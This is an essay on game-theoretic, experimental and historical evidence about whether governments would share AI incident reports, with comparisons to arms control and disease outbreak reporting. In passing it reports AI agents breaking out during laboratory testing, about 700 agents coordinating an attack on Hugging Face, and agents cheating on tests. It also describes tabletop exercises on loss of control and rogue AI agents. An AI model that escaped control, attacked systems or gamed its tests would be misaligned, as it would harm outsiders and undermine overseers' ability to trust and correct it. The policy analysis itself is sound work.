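In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war with Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved. Sharing this information might have persuaded Russia to settle, but Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

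Incident reports have the same problem. A government that writes "our agents escaped, and we have fixed the flaw" could be playing down the damage or advertising how capable its models are. Fearon proves that in his bargaining model such statements convey no information if the sender loses nothing by making them. Whatever its real position, the sender would choose the statement that gets the best response, so the other side ignores it.

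Technical detail makes a report more believable, since the reader can look for the flaw on its own servers. But an attacker could use the same detail. Rivals may therefore struggle to write reports that are both convincing and safe to send. The value of 3 for a low-detail report is probably too high when the reader distrusts the author.

Fearon's argument applies less fully to incident reports than to war. In his model, the two sides each want a larger share of whatever is in dispute, whereas two governments that run the same vulnerable software both want a working fix. He also allows that states can build reputations if they deal with each other often enough in similar situations.

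### Enough transparency, but not too much

Monitoring could take the place of trust, but it may leave the monitored state more vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which might secretly build weapons while the other tries to find out. The first state can open itself to monitoring by admitting inspectors, allowing flights overhead or reporting voluntarily. This makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also reveal information that would help the monitoring state in a war.

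An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces using what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could monitor more closely.

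They support the model with three sets of cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The great powers' most successful agreement covered only large warships, which they could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

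These cases show that the trade-off matters in important negotiations, since their arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they don't show how often it is the deciding factor. Other scholars, for example, give more weight to domestic politics, which Coe and Vaynman treat as largely a consequence of the trade-off.

Members of an incident pool would need to find out whether others were withholding reports, even though the pool wouldn't limit anyone's weapons. In the contribution game, a government that has an incident every three years and values next year's payoffs at 0.9 times this year's reports only if the others would discover at least 19 per cent of withheld incidents. Allies might reach that figure by giving each other's investigators access to company records, but rivals may have no safe way to reach it.

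Coe and Vaynman point out that readers may also infer things a report leaves out, and that the danger depends on which other secrets the state keeps in the same place. An accident involving a chatbot on public sale happens in full view, so a report on it puts few other secrets at risk. A report on a breakout during internal testing could give away details of unreleased models, training methods and security systems. Rivals should therefore find it much easier to exchange reports on public products than on failures inside their laboratories, even though the 2026 breakouts suggest that they may have more to learn from the laboratory failures.

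### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

The example counted anything the rival learned about the author's AI as a loss. But if rivals are racing to develop the technology, knowing more about each other could make both more careful or more reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race encourages secrecy, leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. This argument leaves open whether less secrecy would make the race safer.

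*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was among the first papers to model disclosure between rivals. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if another team's does, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

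Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with probability s − Δ, while staying behind gives it an expected payoff of (1 − e)s. Staying behind is at least as good if s is no higher than Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

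The table applies their formulas to two teams. A higher μ means that skill matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

*Probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

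The race is safest when teams don't know their own capabilities, but governments can't choose not to know theirs. An incident report that reveals how capable a country's AI is would move the race from the fourth column towards the fifth. That raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent for bitter enemies with μ = 2, but lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent for milder rivals with μ = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues explain why disclosing capabilities to rivals can either increase or reduce the danger. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks only when they are weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from a close race, which can also happen between strong teams.

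In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. A state's chance of winning a two-state race rises with its lead, at a rate set by m, the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. Capability, safety and enmity otherwise work much as they do in the earlier model.

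In one model of a race between states, more decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises the chance of victory by more. Public information has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information usually makes the race safer than private information does.

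Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as a case in which uncertainty about a rival made a race more dangerous. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They expect races to be more decisive when the new technology is a later version of an existing one. That describes much of today's AI development, so AI could be one of the exceptions where public information increases the risk, though this is a guess about how decisive an AI race would be.

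Revealing a large lead may not calm a very hostile rival either. In *International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise earlier work by Stafford and others as finding that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants play competing companies for an average of ten rounds and choose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led players to develop unsafely. Governments have far more to lose than these players did, but the result gives reason to doubt that a wide gap always makes a race safer.

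The formal race models can't be used to work out whether a government should report an incident, because the states in them don't choose what to disclose. The models compare races in which states have different information. They also assume that everyone knows how likely a given level of safety is to end in disaster, a belief that incident reports could change. A government that reads about a serious breakout abroad may conclude that its own precautions are weaker than it thought, regardless of what it learns about who is ahead.

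### Is information about failures mainly defensive?

A possible objection to the argument for secrecy is that incident reports describe failures, which people mostly study to avoid repeating. A serious accident in one country could also harm others, so each government has a stake in its rivals' safety.

The payoffs in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model show how large that stake could be. Suppose a rival has an even chance of winning the race, and a report raises the probability that its AI works safely from 0.6 to 0.8. If enmity is 0.5 and nothing else changes, the reporting state gains 0.05 (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) on a scale where its own success is worth 1. If enmity is 1, it gains nothing, because it regards the rival's success as no better than a disaster.

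That calculation assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser can cause one too, even bitter enemies have reason to want each other to be careful. The 2026 breakouts, in which companies' tests harmed outsiders, make this the more realistic assumption. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows, because safety is then a public good and each state can leave more of it to the other. A report that made precautions easier for both sides could be valuable in such a race, provided that neither used the freed resources to go faster.

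The objection is therefore a good reason to share some details, but not necessarily all of them. In the example with w = 3, the author would move from low to medium detail if the added safety of the rival's AI were worth more than 1.5 to it, and from medium to full detail if the further gain in safety were worth more than another 20.

The main reply is that knowledge about safety and knowledge about capability overlap. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can share safety work such as harmful-content detection tools, testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response procedures without making anyone's AI more powerful. Other safety work is much harder to separate from capability. Making a system more reliable also makes it perform better, and methods for overseeing very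 capable AI may improve its general abilities.

Procedures for responding to an incident are easier to share than an account of the incident itself. An explanation of how about 700 agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face would help other companies spot similar behaviour, but it could also help a developer build agents that coordinate better. If a company explained how it stopped its agents from cheating on tests, a competitor could use the same method to train more useful agents.

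*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists four dangers of cooperating on safety. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. A report on how an unreleased model behaves could raise all four concerns, while a report on a repaired flaw in common software raises few of them.

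A government's willingness to share also depends on what it fears most. Blomquist and colleagues note that sharing safety advances is a particular concern for a state that fears a competitor's powerful AI more than AI accidents. Better evidence about accidents might change that state's mind, but some of the evidence would have to come from the reports that such states are reluctant to share.

### Governments that shield their own companies

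A government may also withhold a report to protect a company from lost sales or foreign investigations, even if no rival state would gain from the report. Governments care about these harms because AI companies pay taxes, employ people and supply the armed forces.

But a company can lose more from a report than its country does. If the medium-detail report with w = 1, which was worth 4 to its author, also costs the company 5 in lost business, a government that counts the whole loss will withhold it, since 4 − 5 = −1. If other domestic companies pick up four-fifths of that business, however, the country loses only 1, and reporting leaves it better off by 3. This could easily happen in the United States, which has several leading AI companies. In a country with only one, most of the customers would probably go abroad, so protecting the company would be closer to protecting the national interest.

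Companies can also deter a government from sharing their reports against their wishes by threatening to withhold information. US federal officials depend partly on what developers choose to tell them. If officials pass a candid report to a foreign regulator and the company is fined, it and its competitors will probably say less next time. The government could then lose more information at home than it gains from abroad. A legal duty to report would weaken this threat, although companies could still comply with short, uninformative reports.

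Blomquist and colleagues see a similar problem with safety research. Everyone benefits from it but the company pays for it, so a company that has to share its advances may invest less in making them. This is a reason to compensate companies or protect their trade secrets, but a weaker reason to keep an incident secret, because the national interest also includes the customers and other businesses that a warning would protect. They are less likely to lobby for disclosure, since each of them gains only a little and may not know there was anything to warn about.

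Companies are sometimes more willing to disclose than their governments. American companies that sell in Europe have reason to keep European regulators informed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, even when the US government might prefer that foreign officials knew less about their models' capabilities.

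## Experiments and surveys on who contributes, and when

In the models, each state acts according to its own gains and losses. In experiments, however, many people pay into a shared fund even when they would be better off keeping the money. Economists study this behaviour with the public goods game, which has the same structure as a single round of the incident pool.

### Matching and free-riding

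In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) divided 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens to keep or put into a joint project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so it was worth 1.6 to the group but left its contributor 0.6 worse off. A student who cared only about money would therefore contribute nothing. In the notation of the incident pool, N is 4, b is 0.4 and c is 1.

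The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Each chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do, then filled in a table with how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll picked one member of each group to contribute according to the table, while the other three contributed the amount they had first chosen. Students therefore had a reason to take both answers seriously.

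Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30 per cent, gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens but gave less and less beyond that, and the remaining three followed other patterns.

Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. Fischbacher and colleagues think this could explain why contributions fall in almost all public goods games with several rounds. Suppose a group has one free-rider and three members who each give the average of what the others gave in the previous round. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 2 by the fifth. Contributions would fall faster if the three gave somewhat less than the average, as most conditional cooperators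 did.

If governments behaved like these students, members of an incident pool could report often at first and then stop, even though most would have been willing to report as long as the others did. But the students' tables were based on the others' actual contributions, while governments would have to guess how much their partners were sharing. They might cut back because they wrongly suspected their partners of withholding, or keep reporting because their partners hid incidents well.

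### Letting members punish each other

A year earlier, Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether punishment could stop the decline. They had 112 Zurich students play the same game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some students stayed in the same group of four, while others joined a new random group every round.

In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce that member's earnings. Each penalty point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token and two points cost 2, but ten points cost 30.

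| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New members each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

*Average contribution out of 20 tokens, from Fehr and Gächter.*

The students punished one another, even people they were very unlikely to meet again. Players who cared only about money would never have done so, because of the sanctioning problem. In the groups with fixed members, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 penalty points, which removed about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. Players punished for giving less than the full 20 tokens gave more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases.

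The players also knew that the game would end after ten rounds, which in theory should have undermined cooperation. But when they could punish each other, 82.5 per cent of players in the fixed groups gave everything they had in the final round. A fixed-term pilot scheme for sharing incident reports might therefore work better than theory predicts, if members could still penalise each other after the last reports were due.

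Punishment also wasted money. Until the fourth round, the fixed groups earned less in total than they had without it, although by the end they earned about 20 per cent more. The changing groups earned more with punishment than without it only in the last two rounds. Some players punished people who had given more than average, possibly in revenge for earlier penalties.

Players in the punishment rounds had more information, which might have raised contributions by itself. In a working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) mention two extra sessions in which players saw each member's contribution but couldn't punish. Contributions were no higher than when players saw only the total.

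But punishment depends on knowing who held back. The players knew this exactly, and by how much, as if the members of an incident pool discovered every withheld incident. The experiment gives little guidance on a pool whose members discover one in ten withheld incidents. Penalties also cost the punisher little and reduced only the target's earnings. Two penalty points cost the punisher 2 tokens and took 5 from a player who had earned 25. Trade sanctions could cost the states that imposed them much more. Finally, the states in a pool would not be equally important to it, as the four players were to their group.

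### Do voters want reciprocity?

Governments might find it harder to threaten to stop reporting if their own voters objected. Climate policy offers some evidence, because it also burdens each country for the benefit of all. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) used surveys from 26 countries to test whether citizens want their country's effort to depend on what others do.

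Most people surveyed did not want their country's action to depend on what other countries did. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79 per cent wanted to do as much as possible even if others did less, and 21 per cent wanted to do only as much as others. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86 per cent favoured action whether or not other governments reached an agreement, and 8 per cent wanted to act only if the others did. The World Bank asked whether respondents' countries had a "responsibility" to act, which may have encouraged them to say yes, but the 2009 survey presented both views evenly and produced a similar result.

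Tingley and Tomz also surveyed an online sample of 708 American adults that leaned Democratic. Fifty-five per cent wanted the same US policy whatever other countries did, and 23 per cent consistently wanted the United States to do more when others did more. On average, respondents wanted the United States to cut fossil fuel use more deeply if other countries made cuts, but they didn't want it to relax its efforts if other countries burned more.

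Respondents were much more willing to punish a country by other means. Tingley and Tomz described a country that had said it would use less fossil fuel and then used far more. Only 3 per cent of respondents thought that the United States should burn more in return, but 48 per cent wanted to criticise the country publicly and 37 per cent wanted to cut off trade with it. In another randomly chosen group, who read that the country had made its promise in a treaty, 59 per cent supported criticism and 51 per cent supported cutting off trade.

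If voters felt the same way about AI incidents, they would give little support to a government that stopped warning others because a partner had withheld a report. They might favor penalties outside the pool, especially if the partner had broken a treaty. The comparison is weakest between rivals, since a country that cuts its emissions doesn't give anyone information to use against it. Random assignment makes the evidence for the treaty's effect fairly convincing, but the preference for acting regardless of others comes from ordinary survey questions, and people can easily overstate the sacrifices they would make.

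Governments also don't simply follow these preferences. In 1997 the US Senate resolved that the US should sign no climate agreement that lacked new commitments for developing countries. Yet in nine surveys between 2002 and 2013, about 80 per cent of Americans with an opinion wanted their country to reduce emissions regardless of what others did. Tingley and Tomz suggest that interest groups may be blocking action or leaders may be holding out for concessions. AI companies could similarly lobby against disclosure.

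A government may also persuade other countries more by starting to report than by offering to report only if others do. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with large carbon emissions. Only unconditional pledges by one government raised public support for ambitious climate policies in other countries.

### Security managers who share real incidents

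The closest parallel to an incident pool is a group that exchanges sensitive reports as part of its work. In *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) surveyed the members of MELANI-net, a centre run by the Swiss government where security managers at banks, energy companies, public bodies and other organisations tell each other about cyber threats. Membership and sharing are both voluntary. Of the 424 members, 262 responded in late 2017.

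Mermoud and colleagues asked how often members shared their own security knowledge and how often they commented on threats that others had reported. Such comments are usually how two members begin a more detailed exchange. The researchers then tested which beliefs were associated with each kind of sharing.

| Belief | Commenting on others' reports | Sharing own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reduces security risks | More | No clear link |
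| Other members will help in return | More | More |
| Sharing will bring better pay or job security | No clear link | More |
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | Less | Less |
| Sharing improves one's reputation | No clear link | No clear link |
| Colleagues' information is reliable and useful | No clear link | More |

*Statistically significant links in the fullest model of Mermoud and colleagues, based on 188 members.*

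Members who expected help in return shared more, which fits diffuse reciprocity. But the link between expecting help and sharing their own knowledge is fragile, since it isn't statistically significant in a simpler version of the model. Effort is linked to both kinds of sharing in both versions. Expected pay and job security mattered less to members who trusted their colleagues' information.

A pool might therefore get more reports by making them easier to write, as well as by rewarding states that send them. But a short form would probably leave out the most useful technical details.

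The survey can't show that these beliefs cause people to share. Members who share a lot may expect help because they have already received it. Mermoud and colleagues also relied on members' own accounts of how much they shared, and members who didn't respond may share less. Conditions at the centre were unusually favourable because the Swiss government vets every member and members discuss the details face to face. Even so, the average answer on how often they commented fell between "rarely" (less than 10 per cent of the time) and "occasionally" (about 30 per cent).

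### From individuals to governments

A student decides alone and keeps the money, whereas a government official who approves a report may be blamed if it causes trouble but gains little personally if it prevents an accident abroad. The stakes are also much higher for governments. The Zurich students earned an average of about $21 in one experiment and $32 in the other, while an incident report could affect a country's largest companies or its military position. The experiments also leave out the danger that makes rivals reluctant to report, because no player could use another's tokens to harm them.

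In other respects, cooperation is easier for governments than it was for the students. The students were anonymous, and Fehr and Gächter deliberately prevented them from building individual reputations. Governments know whom they are dealing with and can remember who warned them. Allies could therefore cooperate more than the students did, even if rivals cooperate less.

A government may also fail to report without deciding to stay silent. ISIS Malaysia, a policy institute, had officials, regulators and business representatives respond to a simulated four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation. Its *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* (2026) reports that the participants mostly kept to their own agencies' roles, although the organisers had encouraged them to work together. They were also unsure whether the results of investigations should go through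 the Attorney General's office. The artificial setting may explain some of this.

### Exercises on AI crises

No published survey, wargame or tabletop exercise appears to measure whether officials or experts would disclose an AI incident to another state. The nearest are three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. They debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

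The officials faced something like a reporting penalty at home. The state had publicly backed the developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset. Officials also depended on the developer for information about the model's risks, and found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. This is a reason to agree on reporting terms before an incident. But the crisis involved criminals misusing a model, and officials might be less open about an accident in which the model itself escaped control.

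Other exercises have used scenarios closer to the 2026 breakouts. In April 2025, participants in a Washington simulation played US agencies and foreign governments, including China's, responding to a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes their arguments over how to verify intelligence and contain the danger, but no decision on whether to inform another government. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

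Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran an exercise about competition between the United States and China, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players who thought that the first country to develop human-level AI would gain a lasting edge recommended a more aggressive response. They might also be less willing to tell China about an American accident, though the exercise did not test this.

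Organisers could test it with the exercises they already run. Rich Girven of RAND, the research organisation behind the *Infinite Potential* series, counted 52 sessions in about a year. Organisers could ask players whether to inform another government, and randomly vary whether that government was an ally and whether it had reported its own incidents. Even then, players would know that a bad decision couldn't harm their country.

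## Disease outbreak reporting: what happens to states that report

Governments held the first international conference on cholera in 1851. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the bargain that grew out of such meetings, in which a state tells the others about an outbreak and they limit the damage their health measures do to trade. Governments have often broken both parts of it, so there is a long record of what happens to states that report bad news about themselves.

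### The duty to report and the penalty for reporting

The current rules are the International Health Regulations, an agreement among 196 countries. Governments revised them in 2005, and the new version took effect in June 2007. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding an event on its territory that may be an international health emergency.

The outbreak of SARS, a severe form of pneumonia, made the revision urgent. Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, recounts that a monitoring network alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002. The Chinese government dismissed WHO's first request for information. After a second request in February, it confirmed an outbreak but said it was under control. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March 2003. By June the disease had infected about 8,000 people and killed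 more than 800, according to Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009). Under the old rules, WHO could not warn its members about an outbreak without the affected country's consent. The new rules let it share information from other sources if the risk is serious enough and the country will not cooperate.

China had reason to fear the consequences of reporting. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost productivity, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007).

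The revised regulations require governments to justify such barriers scientifically, but WHO cannot punish those that don't. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, sees the underlying problem as one of commitment. Governments can't credibly promise not to overreact to an outbreak, so a country that discovers one has reason to hide it.

### When a government gains by reporting

Malani and Laxminarayan model a government's choice of whether to report an outbreak. The government tests for an outbreak, and only it sees the result, which may be wrong. If it reports a positive result, WHO sends medical aid, and trading partners impose sanctions of size S to keep the disease out. If it doesn't report, it gets no aid, and its partners may still impose precautionary sanctions of size R because they suspect a hidden outbreak.

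Let v be the probability that a positive test is correct, and L the loss from a full epidemic. An outbreak grows into an epidemic with probability p₀ without aid and p₁ with it. The government gains by reporting if

v(p₀ − p₁)L > S − R

The left side is the value of the aid, and the right side is the model's reporting penalty, the extra sanctions that a report brings. All the numbers in the table are invented. L is 100, and aid lowers the chance of an epidemic from 0.5 to 0.2.

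| Situation | v | Value of aid | S | R | Penalty (S − R) | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 18 | 25 | 5 | 20 | No |
| Partners are more suspicious of silence | 0.6 | 18 | 25 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Better test, same sanctions | 0.9 | 27 | 25 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| Better test, partners adjust their sanctions | 0.9 | 27 | 35 | 3 | 32 | No |
| Original test, rumours of an outbreak | 0.8 | 24 | 32 | 15 | 17 | Yes |

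In the model (second row), sanctions discourage reporting only to the extent that they hit reporting states harder than silent ones, so harsher treatment of silent states makes reporting more attractive. Precautionary sanctions are common. In 2005 Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries over bird flu, and in 2006 the French ate 20 per cent less poultry before anyone had found the disease in France.

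Better tests can instead discourage reporting. They make aid more valuable, because WHO wastes less of it on false alarms. But trading partners also take a positive report more seriously, so they raise S. They worry less about undetected outbreaks, so they lower R. If they change S and R enough, as in the fourth row, a government that would have reported under the old sanctions will not report. Malani and Laxminarayan show only that this is possible.

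Rumours, such as press reports of full hospitals, work differently because a government can't suppress them by staying silent. A rumour raises R as well as S. More accurate rumours also have a drawback, because partners relax when they hear none. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), the published version of the model, concludes that informal surveillance is less likely than better testing to discourage disclosure.

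The 2007 paper also considers an audit that would show trading partners how likely a country is to have an outbreak. The safest countries would ask for one to escape precautionary sanctions. Partners would then judge the remaining countries to be riskier, so the safest of those would want an audit too. Under certain conditions, this continues until only the riskiest country is unaudited. The AI equivalent would be a government letting outsiders examine how well it supervises its developers, though a rival's inspectors might learn too much.

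The model assumes that a country can't contain an outbreak without WHO's help, so a government that doesn't intend to report has no reason to look for outbreaks. A government that discovers an AI breakout can order repairs without telling anyone abroad, so it has a reason to look even if it plans to stay silent. The threat of a penalty could still weaken its reason to look for incidents that mainly endanger foreigners.

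The model covers a single round, so governments have no reputation to protect. WHO also cannot encourage reporting by threatening to refuse aid later, because once a country has reported, helping it is in WHO's own interest. In related work summarised in Resources, Malani and Laxminarayan suggest making sanctions proportional to the outbreak's size when the country reports it, which would reward early reports.

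### Do penalties and rewards change what governments report?

The most direct test is *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014), which studies meningitis reporting by 54 African countries around two events that changed the consequences of a report. In 1987 an outbreak struck pilgrims at Mecca, and the next year Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination. Governments may have feared that reporting cases would lead Saudi officials to single out their pilgrims, many of whom could not afford the $55 vaccine. In 1996 WHO began supplying subsidised vaccine, but only to countries whose reports showed an epidemic.

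Under the Saudi rules, the share of countries that reported any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year. Once access to vaccine depended on reporting, the share rose by about 6 points a year. Measles reports, which neither event should have affected, showed no significant change in trend. Compared with the trend in measles reports, the rise after 1996 remains clear, but the earlier fall is only marginally significant.

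The fall in reports was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Countries outside the belt had few past cases and could plausibly claim to have none, which a country in the belt could not. If reports had fallen because vaccination prevented outbreaks, they should have fallen inside the belt as well. WHO also standardised its reporting method when the vaccine scheme began, which probably explains part of the later rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole rise, because better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside.

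Governments may also report late because they haven't yet found the outbreak. Chan and colleagues measured how long outbreaks took to be discovered and to become public in a 2010 study of 281 outbreaks that appeared in WHO's bulletin, *Disease Outbreak News*, between 1996 and 2009. They left out seasonal diseases and isolated cases, among others. They searched official reports and three informal monitoring systems for the dates when each outbreak began, was discovered and first became public. The median outbreak took 23 days to discover and 32 days to become public. The time to discovery fell by 7.3 per cent a year, and the time to become public fell by 6.2 per cent. Timothy Brewer, one of the researchers, told MDedge that the median time to discovery fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008.

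Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the data to 347 outbreaks and found that progress had slowed. Over the whole period, the delay before discovery fell by 5.5 per cent a year and the delay before public communication fell by 2.5 per cent a year. They also compared outbreaks before and after the revised regulations took effect.

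| | Before discovery | Before public communication |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay, 1996–2014 | 20 days | 32 days |
| Average yearly improvement | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Speed after June 2007 relative to before (hazard ratio) | 1.84 | 1.18 (not significant) |

*From Kluberg and colleagues. A hazard ratio above 1 means that outbreaks reached the milestone sooner.*

These figures fit the idea that governments got better at finding outbreaks without becoming equally willing to announce them, but they are weak evidence about the regulations. When Kluberg and colleagues split the data at other years, discovery improved most with the split at 2005, two years before the new rules applied. Journalists and doctors also make outbreaks public, so the second delay doesn't measure government reporting alone. Any outbreak that a government successfully hid would not appear in the data.

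Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) analyses how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and finds evidence that unwillingness, as well as inability, delays reports. Worsnop concludes that better surveillance may not produce faster reports unless reporting also does governments less economic and political harm. The evidence has to be indirect, since datasets don't include governments' reasons for concealing outbreaks.

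Inability to report is still a large part of the problem. Field epidemiologists surveyed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described shortages of staff, tests and funding below the national level, along with political and bureaucratic obstacles. A health ministry may fail to notify WHO because a province never told it. Similarly, Australia's leaders first heard of the Medicare breach three months after it happened.

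Ge asks what happens when a government can no longer keep an outbreak quiet. In Ge's model, countries with close political and economic ties to the major powers report willingly because they can expect aid and because a border closure would hurt the countries that imposed it. Isolated countries expect closures and little help, so they stay silent unless WHO is likely to publish anyway. After the 2007 reform, outbreak reports rose for countries isolated from the United States and its allies, relative to other countries. Ge found no such rise for countries isolated from China or Russia.

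Some of the rise may reflect WHO's behaviour rather than governments', because Ge counts items in WHO's own bulletin and the reform gave WHO more freedom to publish. The reform also widened the duty to report, which may explain part of the rise. Still, the pattern fits Malani and Laxminarayan's reasoning about rumours, because a government loses less by reporting something that will come out anyway.

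### South Africa and the Omicron variant

In mid-November 2021, South African laboratories noticed an odd result in Covid-19 tests from Gauteng province, and sequencing revealed a heavily mutated virus. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five nearby countries. On 26 November WHO named the variant Omicron, EU members agreed to restrict travel from southern Africa, and the United States announced a ban on most travellers from eight countries in the region.

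WHO had advised against such bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that they amounted to punishing the country for being good at sequencing. The bans began at the start of the summer tourist season, and the loss of flights also delayed deliveries of chemicals that scientists needed to keep tracking the variant.

The travel bans did not keep Omicron out. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the Netherlands had stopped any flights. Britain took the African countries off its red list on 15 December and the United States lifted its ban on 31 December, when the variant was already spreading widely in both countries. The bans may have slowed its arrival a little, but they harmed South Africa immediately, and the evidence that might have spared it emerged only days later.

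Four of the six countries on Britain's first list had not reported any cases. In Malani and Laxminarayan's terms, these four faced precautionary sanctions, so reporting a case would have added little to their penalty. South Africa's penalty for reporting was probably also smaller than the bans suggest, because reporting mostly brought the bans forward. Botswana and Hong Kong had found the variant too, and South African scientists were sharing their data openly, so the government could hardly have kept the discovery secret for long.

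South Africa received little in return for reporting Omicron beyond some technical help from WHO, which makes the case a clear example of a reporting penalty. It is much weaker evidence that penalties deter reporting, because South Africa reported Omicron even though its announcement of the Beta variant a year earlier had drawn a similar reaction. Nobody knows whether the travel bans led other governments to delay their own reports.

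### Indonesia's bird flu samples

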